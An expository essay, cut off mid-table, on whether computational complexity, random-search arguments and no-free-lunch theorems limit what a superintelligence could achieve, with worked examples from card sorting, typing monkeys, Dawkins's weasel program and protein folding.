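# Brute-force search and the limits of intelligence

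## The argument from astronomical search times

Brute-force search means trying every candidate answer to a problem in turn until one passes a check. For example, a computer can look for a password by trying every possible one. The set of all candidates is called the search space, and for many practical problems it is so large that no machine could get through it in the lifetime of the universe. Computer scientists have studied such problems since the 1960s as part of computational complexity theory, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

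In debates about artificial intelligence, some writers draw a conclusion about minds from this theory. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would face the same search spaces as everybody else. If all it can do there is draw candidates by chance, it is in the position of the proverbial monkey at a typewriter, and its intelligence buys it very little. In steps, the argument runs:

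1. Hard problems have search spaces that grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
2. For many of these problems, nothing much better than trying candidates exists.
3. This holds for every mind, because it is a fact about the problem and not about the solver.
4. So a superintelligence is barely better placed than people are.

The chain is a composite. Several authors hold parts of it, and some who accept the first three steps stop short of the fourth.

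### How fast a search space grows

Suppose a host is deciding which of ten acquaintances to invite to dinner. Each is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible guest lists. An eleventh acquaintance doubles the number. This is exponential growth, in which each unit increase in size multiplies the number of candidates by a fixed factor. A computer that checks a billion billion lists a second would need about a second to check every list for 60 acquaintances, some 40,000 years for 100, and about three million times the present age of the universe for 140.

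Physics limits how much better hardware can help. A theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin caps the number of distinct states a physical system can pass through per second, in proportion to its energy. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this cap to all the energy in the observable universe over the universe's age, and calculated that the universe could have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations since the Big Bang. A search over 400 yes-or-no choices has 2<sup>400</sup>, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>, candidates. A computer made of everything in the observable universe could not have checked them all by now, even at one operation per candidate.

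In the essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye writes that scheduling, planning and simulation have search spaces that grow exponentially, and that even the best physically possible computer would be limited by the Margolus–Levitin bound, the speed of light and the heat that computing gives off.

Size alone doesn't make a problem hard, though. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, only one of which is sorted. Merge sort, which sorts small piles and then merges them pairwise, finds that order in at most 249 comparisons, without trying the orders one by one. It works because the problem has structure, meaning regularities that let a solver rule out many candidates at once. For example, learning that the seven comes before the nine can eliminate half of the orders still possible.

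The same example gives a lower bound, a proof that every method needs at least a stated number of steps. A comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. After 225 comparisons, more than one order can still be left, so no solver that sorts by comparing cards can guarantee finishing in fewer than 226. This limit applies to every solver, as the argument requires, but it is tiny, so the argument depends almost entirely on its second step.

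### Easy problems, hard problems and the worst case

Complexity theorists distinguish easy problems from hard ones mainly by whether a computer can solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs a hundred times as many for an input ten times as large, which is often manageable. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a yes answer in polynomial time when given evidence for that answer.

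Suppose the host's acquaintances impose conditions that each name three people, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away." The host needs a guest list that meets every condition. Anyone can check a proposed list by reading down the conditions, but finding one that works is harder. This is a form of the satisfiability problem called 3SAT. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the obvious method is to check all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, which here are the possible guest lists for n people.

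Satisfiability is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A programmer can rewrite any question in NP, such as one about timetables or circuit layouts, as a moderately larger guest-list puzzle that has a solution exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. A fast general method for the puzzle would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, gives satisfiability as an example, along with finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities and choosing the most valuable load for a bag that holds a limited weight. The essay by Adams, who is at the investment firm Pebblebed, is the most forthright recent statement of the argument.

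No fast general method is known for any of these, and nearly every expert believes that none exists, which is the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP. This conjecture is weaker than the second step, because it would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and a method can be much faster than brute force without running in polynomial time. For example, a method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would not run in polynomial time, but it would handle 400 choices in 2<sup>20</sup> steps, about a million. The claim that nothing much better than trying candidates exists requires a stronger hardness conjecture (a lower bound that experts believe but have not proved). The best known of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026, but by so small a margin that Brunner and colleagues expect most of the results that depend on it to survive with slightly altered exponents.

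The second gap, which is wider in practice, is between the worst case and the typical case. An instance is one particular case of a problem, such as one host with one set of conditions. NP-hardness concerns the hardest instance of a given size, not the instances that usually come up. The two can differ greatly in difficulty, even in sorting. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares merge sort with Quicksort, which in its worst case needs a number of steps proportional to n². Quicksort is still faster on most lists. The lists that slow it down matter mainly when an adversary picks them, and attackers have stalled computers by sending them such lists.

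Yue Zhang (2026) argues in *What AI Cannot Solve* that the mathematical limits on AI concern guarantees across all inputs and "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". Zhang is writing about cryptography, where a cipher designer can't rely on the absence of a general solver, because an attacker needs to solve only the instances in use. In other fields the same fact is useful, because people can give up the guarantee and use a heuristic, a method that often works well but isn't certain to.

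### Why the solver should not matter

Raye writes, "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner." Adams says of would-be superintelligences that the intractability results "don't care how smart they are". Statements like these rest on two separate claims, one about methods and one about machines.

By definition, a lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, so even a cleverer inventor of algorithms cannot find one that beats it.

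The claim about machines is less obvious, since a laptop, a supercomputer and a brain work differently. It rests on the extended Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by fixed rules. The original Church–Turing thesis is that such a machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. The extended thesis is that a Turing machine, usually one with access to random numbers, can imitate any physically realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown.

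Suppose a Turing machine imitating the exotic computer takes the square of its number of steps, and that a Turing machine needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> steps for some problem. Then the exotic computer needs at least 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. If it needed fewer, the Turing machine could imitate it and finish in under 2<sup>n</sup>, which contradicts the assumption. The exotic computer is much faster, but its running time is still exponential, and with 800 choices the number of steps it needs reaches Lloyd's ceiling.

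The extended thesis is a claim about physics, not a theorem, and quantum computers are the main reason to doubt it in its current form. No known method lets an ordinary computer simulate a large quantum computer without exponential slowdown. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes two relevant experiments in a blog post titled *Updates!*. In one, a 103-qubit processor measured how information scrambles in a many-particle system, with a reported speed-up over the best classical methods. In the other, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China ran a sampling task with 3,050 photons faster than all existing simulations of a standard kind, though directly checking the outputs on a classical computer would take exponential time. Most theorists have responded by replacing the Turing machine in the thesis with a quantum computer. They still don't expect quantum computers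 to solve NP-hard problems efficiently, because the known quantum speed-up for plain search only reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. That halves the exponent, but the search time still grows exponentially.

Brains come under the thesis because they are physical systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources. They mention one well-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may involve new and possibly uncomputable physics. That conjecture is about whether simulation is possible at all. For speed, a rough piece of bookkeeping does most of the work. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each of which fires at most some hundreds of times a second and passes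 signals to some thousands of others. To imitate this step by step would cost a computer an enormous amount of work per second of thought, but the cost grows in proportion to the length of the thought and not exponentially. A brain that could crack large NP-hard instances quickly would thus be a recipe for a computer that could do the same, only slower by a fixed factor. (If brains made use of large-scale quantum effects, for which there is little evidence, the quantum version of the thesis would cover them.)

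So the third step is fairly well supported. It establishes that the same bounds apply to everyone, but not that everyone is equally close to them.

### From equal limits to equal ability

The best reason to believe the fourth step comes from arithmetic. In a brute-force search over yes-or-no choices, a computer F times as fast can handle only log₂ F more choices. A million times the speed adds about 20 choices, and a trillion times adds about 40. If people can search 60 choices and a superintelligence has a trillion times their computing power, it can search about 100.

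Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, used this kind of reasoning in 2016 as one of six arguments against a runaway growth of machine intelligence. "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity," he wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. A computer that doubles in speed every year can add one acquaintance a year to the guest-list search. Progress is even slower when the search is over orderings, because going from 52 items to 53 multiplies the search space by 53, which takes almost six years of doubling to offset.

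Walsh anticipated the objection about worst cases and conceded that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. He replied that the quality of heuristics has limits too, so some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman mind that settles for approximate answers. He gave no example, but a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001 supplies one. It applies to guest-list puzzles in which every condition names three different people. A host who tosses a coin for each acquaintance will meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight ways of settling three people's attendance breaks a given condition. Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even for puzzles that have a perfect solution. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction than coin tossing achieves on average.

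The astronomical search times are for the worst case. Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that its growth would run away.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the fourth step more bluntly in a paper of 2015. If P ≠ NP, he wrote, certain problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and improvements will come "from additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". The second half does not follow from the first. When people have to settle for approximate answers, a better approximation method is precisely what a cleverer mind might find. By 2017, when Yampolskiy quoted the sentence in *The Singularity May Be Near*, he had softened: a machine need not solve the unsolvable to count as superintelligent, and quantum or other new kinds of computing might avoid many of the limits. (On NP-hard problems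 that is more hope than most theorists would allow.)

Adams comes closest to making the whole argument. He argues that any superintelligence would face intractable problems everywhere, as humanity does. He thinks this is good for safety, and proposes that people who want barriers around AI build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Raye accepts the same limits. At the end of his essay, he asks whether they mean that a superintelligence won't get far, and answers "yes and no". He thinks omniscience is out of reach, but that better use of the computing power already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge", as sharper conclusions lead to better experiments and those experiments to better data.

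The card example shows how Raye and Adams can agree about the bounds but disagree about what follows from them. A child who keeps shuffling the pack until it is sorted by chance and a librarian who merges piles are both subject to the lower bound of 226 comparisons, but the librarian finishes in minutes and the child never will. Agents subject to the same limit can therefore differ enormously in ability, and how far an agent could improve on current methods depends on how far those methods are from the limit.

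### Branwen's premises

Branwen set out to identify every assumption needed to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will matter little. He was criticizing, among others, the writer Ramez Naam, whose version of the argument concerns the difficulty of designing intelligence itself. Branwen's reconstruction goes beyond the four steps above to cover how an AI's abilities would affect the world, and he finds a weakness in almost every step.

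The argument begins with the premise that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as NP-hard. Branwen answers that the proofs of hardness assume a solver who wants exact, optimal answers to every instance with no risk of error, and that a practical agent can give up any of these demands. It can accept a small probability of error or a slightly suboptimal answer. It can also specialise. For example, a program that sorts only whole numbers can put each one into a numbered slot, so the lower bound on comparisons does not apply. Finally, it can change the problem, as when someone paints lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot that steers badly does not need better steering.

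The next premise is that an agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes. Branwen does not rebut it separately, but the answers just listed also apply to it.

The argument also assumes that if everyone can manage only small sizes, the best agent will manage only slightly larger ones. Branwen objects that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, the differences in speed that come from hardware and careful programming, and that these can span several orders of magnitude. A powerful agent can also acquire more computers. A million times the computing power allows inputs a thousand times as large if the running time grows like n², but only 20 more choices if it truly grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, and "slightly larger" is a fair description of that gain. The objection therefore works only for mildly hard problems, or together with the earlier point that agents can often avoid the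 exponential method.

Branwen's remaining objections concern effects in the world rather than computation. The reconstruction assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and Branwen replies that in a competition a small edge can win the whole prize, as when a horse wins by a fraction of a second. It also assumes that slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects, and he replies that advantages compound. He calculates from their ratings that the chess program Komodo would have an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which rises to about 99.8 per cent over a match of five. Finally, it assumes that if one AI has little effect, all of them together have little. He replies that software is easy to copy, and that billions of digital minds would transform society even if they were no better than people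 at any hard problem.

Branwen supports this by quoting Aaronson, who accepts the third step but denies the fourth. Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains just as much as electronic computers, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. To defeat humanity, he adds, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

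### Whether complexity theory sets any practical bound

Max H, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a more sweeping objection. In the first item of *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), he argues that computational complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human capabilities. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no deterministic algorithm, even one run by a superintelligence, solves every instance in polynomial time. But a solver that needs to handle only one instance may exploit a regularity in it, use a heuristic or an approximation, or find a way not to need the answer.

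In the discussion below the post, a commenter made an argument very close to the typewriter version. The commenter suggested that planning and neural networks can hold off the explosion of possibilities for a while, but that "intelligence will eventually boil down to searching the best answer by trying", as evolution does. Max H replied with the examples of the internal combustion engine and the computer processor. Testing random arrangements of parts would be a hopeless way to design either, and billions of years of evolution produced neither, yet human engineers designed both. He called this weak evidence, which seems right, because it shows that those design problems had structure people could find but leaves open whether the next one does.

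He also granted that some ciphers will probably withstand even a superintelligence. That is a practical limit, and people rely on it to protect their savings, so "nothing practical" is too strong. He answered that an agent able to take the computer apart would not need to break the cipher, but this concerns what a mind can get done rather than what it can compute.

Genewein and colleagues take a more moderate position. They write that the limits of practical computation do apply to advanced AI, but that these are often worst-case bounds, and approximate methods often do far better in practice. It is therefore hard to infer from the limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. They also observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and nearly every other domain beyond toy examples, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently.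 The argument's advocates are therefore right that brute force is hopeless, but how often it is the only option left is still in dispute.

General theory can't settle that, because the answer depends on the problem. Each problem with an astronomical search space raises two separate questions. The first is whether solvers can avoid the search, either by exploiting structure in the instances that actually arise or by accepting an answer that is good enough. The second is whether the difficulty limits all solvers equally or stops some much sooner than others.

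## Typing at random, and what feedback changes

Émile Borel's *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913) introduced the typing monkeys to mathematics. The paper was about statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the random motion of molecules. Borel imagined a million monkeys typing at random for ten hours a day. He treated an exact match between their output and all the books in the world's richest libraries as so unlikely that it would never happen, and said that even a brief violation of the laws of statistical mechanics was less likely.

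The image is now better known for the opposite lesson, that a monkey hitting keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type the complete works of Shakespeare. This is the infinite monkey theorem. The proof divides the endless output into blocks as long as the target text. Each block has the same tiny chance p of matching the target, so the chance that the first n blocks all miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem holds for any text, but it puts no limit on the wait. The argument about superintelligence concerns solvers with limited time, so the relevant question is how much a monkey can type before time runs out.

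### Finite monkeys

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, answered that question for chimpanzees. They assumed that each chimpanzee presses one key per second, day and night, on a 30-key keyboard for a billion seconds, or just over 30 years. They also assumed that the population stays at its present size of about 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10<sup>100</sup> years from now. With 30 keys, a text of L characters takes about 30<sup>L</sup> keystrokes on average.

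| Target text | Expected keystrokes | Chance in one chimpanzee's lifetime | Chance for all chimpanzees before heat death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | about 5% | almost certain |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10<sup>−25</sup> | almost certain |
| The children's book *Curious George* (1,800 words) | 10<sup>15,155</sup> | 10<sup>−15,146</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>−15,043</sup> |
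| All of Shakespeare (884,647 words) | 10<sup>7,448,366</sup> | 10<sup>−7,448,357</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>−7,448,254</sup> |

On these assumptions, all the chimpanzees that will ever live make about 6 × 10<sup>112</sup> keystrokes. That is enough to expect them to type a given text of about 76 characters, roughly a line of print. Doubling the population would increase that length by less than a quarter of a character.

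Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, imagines an "educated" monkey that still types at random but produces only statistically typical English. He uses an estimate that English carries about 0.863 bits of information per character, so there are about 2<sup>0.863L</sup> typical texts of L characters. Each additional character therefore multiplies the educated monkey's waiting time by about 1.8 and the ordinary monkey's by 27 (on a keyboard with only letters and a space bar). At human typing speed, the educated monkey needs about three hours to produce "To be or not to be", and the ordinary one needs 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> years.

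For the whole of *Hamlet*, however, the times are 10<sup>42,277</sup> and 10<sup>232,784</sup> years, and Kontoyiannis calls both "equally entirely hopeless". The educated monkey exploits structure, which slows the exponential growth but doesn't end it, and the monkey still learns nothing from its failures.

### Problems with feedback and black-box problems

Learning from failures shortens the search much more. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks how long a monkey would take to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*, on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The phrase has 28 characters, so there are 27<sup>28</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, possible strings.

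Now suppose that after each try someone tells the solver which letters are right. The solver can settle the first position in at most 27 tries, then the second, and so on, for a total of at most 27 × 28 = 756 tries. Without feedback, the 27 possibilities for each position multiply. With it, they add. (A cleverer solver would type 28 As, then 28 Bs and so on, and would have the phrase within 27 tries.)

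The feedback can be much less detailed than this. If the solver learned only whether the target comes alphabetically before or after its latest try, it could halve the remaining candidates each time and finish within 134 tries. A password check also gives a yes-or-no answer, but the answer is almost always no, and each no eliminates only one candidate. Computer scientists call a system a "black box" if it reveals nothing about its inner workings. Here, a black-box problem is one in which a try reveals only whether that one candidate is right.

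Intelligence hardly helps on a black-box problem if all N candidates are equally likely to be the one right answer. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003) gives a formula by which a solver that never repeats itself needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, whatever order it follows. A monkey that forgets its earlier tries needs N on average, so the best possible mind is only about twice as fast. The typewriter argument is right about problems of this kind, for which theorists have proved lower bounds, but it is wrong about hard problems in general if most of them offer better clues.

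### The weasel program

Dawkins wrote a program to show how evolution benefits from feedback. It starts with 28 random characters and copies them many times, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target phrase, however slightly, and makes the next generation from that one. In a run Dawkins published, the phrase appeared in generation 43. His first version of the program took about half an hour. He estimated that the same computer would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years if it picked all 28 characters at random again on each try.

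The copying errors are as blind as the monkey's typing, so the whole gain comes from keeping partial successes, which Dawkins called cumulative selection.

The program needs the target phrase to score the copies, so it has the answer from the start. Dawkins raised this objection himself, writing that evolution has no distant goal and selects only for survival and reproduction in the short term. He meant the program only to illustrate the difference between cumulative selection and pure chance. His later book *Climbing Mount Improbable* describes more realistic programs that evolve spider webs and score each web by the flies it catches, so the programmers did not need to know what the best web looked like.

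This reply works wherever a solver can measure how good a candidate is without knowing the best one. For example, an engineer can measure an engine's fuel consumption and keep the changes that reduce it. The reply does not work for a black-box problem, where every wrong candidate gets the same score. Scores can also mislead, since a spider's web may catch more flies than any slight variation of it and still be far worse than one with a very different design.

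### The no-free-lunch theorem

A famous theorem seems to show that even good feedback is useless on average. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider problems with a finite set of candidates and a rule that gives each candidate one of finitely many scores. A search method uses the scores it has seen so far to pick the next untried candidate. Its performance after m tries can be measured by any quantity that depends only on those m scores, such as the highest.

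The theorem is that for any two methods a and b, any number of tries m, any performance measure c and any value k,

Σ<sub>f</sub> δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ<sub>f</sub> δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Here f runs over all possible problems, and Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that method a sees in its first m tries on problem f. δ is 1 if the two quantities after it are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which one method performs at exactly level k. The two methods have equal counts at every level, so their average performance is equal too. Since one of them can be random search without repeats, every method does exactly as well as random search when averaged over all possible problems. Even a method that always moves towards lower scores finds the highest score as quickly, on average, as one that moves towards higher scores.

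The theorem is about the number of tries, not computing time. It also covers only methods that learn about a problem by scoring complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude, for example, branch and bound, which scores partial solutions and can discard every way of completing a bad one.

Three candidates are enough to see why the theorem is true. If A, B and C can each be right (1) or wrong (0), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. The table compares two methods. One always tries A, B and C in that order. The other starts with A, then tries B if A was right and C if A was wrong.

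| A | B | C | Scores seen in fixed order | Scores seen by the reacting method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The reacting method does better on the second problem and worse on the third. Across all eight problems, though, every method produces each of the eight possible lists of scores exactly once. Whichever candidate it tries first is right in four problems and wrong in the other four. Either way, four problems remain possible, and any candidate it tries next is right in two of them and wrong in two. The last candidate is right in one of the two remaining problems and wrong in the other.

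Performance depends only on the list of scores, so all methods have the same total. For example, every method finds a right answer on its first try in four problems, on its second in two and on its third in one. The remaining problem has no right answer. The same proof works for more candidates and more possible scores.

### Can intelligence beat random search?

This does not rule out an intelligence that beats random search. If it did, the same reasoning would apply to people, and would imply that engineers are no better than monkeys at designing engines.

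The mistake is to treat the average over all possible problems as an average over the problems that solvers face. In the table, a solver that finds that A is right learns nothing about B, because B is right in exactly half of the remaining problems. Giving every problem equal weight assumes that the scores are like independent coin tosses, and the theorem shows that intelligence is useless under that assumption, because a solver can't learn anything about an untried candidate from the ones it has tried.

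Igel and Toussaint showed that the theorem's conclusion holds exactly when any two problems with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely. With three candidates, each either right or wrong, there are eight possible problems, and a lone right answer must be as likely to be A as B or C. There are 255 ways to choose one or more of the eight problems as the ones that matter. If the chosen problems are equally likely, only 15 of these selections meet the condition, and the proportion falls very quickly as the search space grows. The condition also fails if neighbouring candidates can't differ in score by the largest possible amount, which is common in engineering because a small change to a design usually has a limited effect on how well it works.

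Almost all the problems in the theorem's average are patternless as well. A problem with N candidates, each right or wrong, amounts to a list of N binary digits. The length of the shortest computer program that prints a list is its Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of how much pattern the list contains. Short programs are scarce, so at most one list in 512 has a program that is even ten digits shorter than the list itself. For the 10<sup>40</sup> candidates in Dawkins's example, a typical problem would thus take about 10<sup>40</sup> digits to state. Any problem that a person can write down belongs to a minute and unusually orderly minority. (Some arguments that nobody could ever build an intelligent program rest on similar counting.)

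Wolpert himself rejects the inference. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that the theorems "in no sense" advocate treating all problems as equally likely. In his account, what matters is how well a method fits the problems it meets. The probability that a method reaches a given level of performance is the sum of the probabilities of the problems on which it does so. Only the world determines how probable each problem is, and only the method determines which problems are included in the sum. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) counts Wolpert and Macready among those who discouraged "nihilistic" interpretations and advised people to tailor their methods to their problems.

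But Wolpert warns that even though real problems are not equally likely, their uneven distribution could just as well favour a bad method. Suppose one scientist always chooses the theory that best predicted new data, and another always chooses the one that predicted worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well. No sensible person would follow the second scientist, so everyone is assuming something about the actual world, but according to Wolpert nobody has managed to state that assumption formally.

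### Giving simple problems more weight

One possible missing assumption is that simple problems are more likely than complicated ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives each problem a weight proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight. A computer that runs coin tosses as its program generates problems with roughly these probabilities, so the weights suit someone who assumes only that some program generated the problem.

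With these weights, some methods beat others once the search space is large enough. The proof compares two problems that each have one right answer. If the right answer is the first candidate, a short program can describe the problem however large the search space is. For some other positions, the program needs about log₂ N digits. The two problems contain the same scores in a different arrangement but have different weights, which violates the condition that Igel and Toussaint found.

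Everitt and colleagues also proved that this advantage is limited. For every method, the average number of tries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to N. This is because of needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are black-box problems with one right answer. A program can describe such a problem with little more than the position of that answer. The position takes about 133 binary digits for Dawkins's phrase, whereas describing a typical patternless problem takes 10<sup>40</sup>. Needle problems therefore keep at least a fixed share of the total weight however large the search space becomes, and each takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average.

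This bound is weak in practice. Everitt and colleagues note that for a method with a 100-digit description, the constant of proportionality may be around 2<sup>−100</sup>. With 10<sup>40</sup> candidates, the bound would guarantee only that the method needs at least several billion tries on average. That average can also be high because of a few hopeless problems, even if the method solves most of the others quickly. Still, the result shows that a problem can be simple to describe and yet offer no clues to its solution.

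Simplicity helps more with prediction. Under the corresponding no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of labelling examples yes or no. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are nothing like this average. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would require. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images for networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned rules that held for new data, although the tables had no spatial pattern.

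Goldblum and colleagues conclude that very different subjects tend towards simple patterns, and that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can therefore handle many of them. They point out that general-purpose networks have replaced specialised programs in one field after another.

Wolpert would not count this as a refutation. He wrote that earlier work in the same spirit "simply makes an assumption" in favour of short programs, which is consistent with his theorem. That seems logically correct. But people make much the same assumption whenever they learn from experience, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be at a greater disadvantage than they are.

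### The LeCun–Hassabis dispute

The theorem came up again in December 2025, when two leading AI researchers disagreed about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

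Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system needs some specialisation in the kinds of problem it learns. But he argued that a general system can, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He found it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

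LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis to mean something weaker by general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans have neither, because even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

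This is a fair answer to Hassabis's argument from principle. A monkey with enough time can type any book, and a brute-force search with enough time can find any answer in a finite search space. We learn little about a solver's intelligence from what it could do with unlimited time, since astronomical search spaces are difficult because time is limited.

Goldfeder and colleagues are less convincing when they use the no-free-lunch theorem against generality. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will outperform it. That may be true, but the theorem is not about energy and would hold even for a solver with unlimited computing power. It also doesn't favour specialists, since they too do no better than random search when averaged over all problems. It implies only that a successful method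 must suit its problems, and a single method may suit a great many problems if they share enough structure. For this reason, Goldblum and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the theorem.

Both sides of the dispute think intelligence is useful. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as the goal with a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

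## Protein folding

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, such as speeding up chemical reactions and carrying oxygen in the blood. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A gene specifies their order. Most chains fold into one shape, the native state, which largely determines what the protein does. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that small proteins he had unfolded in a test tube could regain their native state on their own. He concluded that the order of the amino acids fixes the shape, and that the native state is the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one.

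Protein folding poses two search problems. The molecule has to reach its native state, and a biologist may want to predict that state from the order of its amino acids alone.

### Levinthal's puzzle

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possible one. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the usual version of his argument. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links, and if each link can take three positions, the chain has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. At 10<sup>13</sup> tries a second, it would need about 10<sup>27</sup> years to go through them, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less. Levinthal inferred that proteins don't search at random, and suggested that each follows a definite pathway.

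Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a small bias is enough to explain the speed. In their model, each link has one correct position and v incorrect ones, and an incorrect position costs extra energy U. Heat keeps jolting the links, so each one switches back and forth at random, independently of the others. A correct link goes wrong at rate k<sub>0</sub>, and an incorrect one comes right at rate k<sub>1</sub>. The bias enters through the ratio of these rates,

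K = k<sub>0</sub>/k<sub>1</sub> = v·e<sup>−U/kT</sup>,

where kT is the typical energy of a jolt at temperature T. For a chain of N links, the average time to reach the fully correct shape is then approximately

(1/Nk<sub>0</sub>) × (1 + K)<sup>N</sup>.

The formula reflects how each link divides its time. K is the time a link spends in incorrect positions divided by the time it spends in the correct one, so it is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time. All N links are correct together for a fraction 1/(1 + K)<sup>N</sup>. Each time the chain reaches that state, it stays for about 1/Nk<sub>0</sub> before one of the links moves to an incorrect position. The average wait between visits is therefore about (1 + K)<sup>N</sup> times as long as a visit.

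The table applies the formula to a chain of 100 links, each with two possible incorrect positions. It uses Zwanzig and colleagues' assumption that an incorrect link switches to its correct position at a rate of a billion times per second.

| Energy cost U of an incorrect position | K | 1 + K | Average time to fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 3 | about 10<sup>29</sup> years |
| 1 kT | 0.74 | 1.74 | about 400,000 years |
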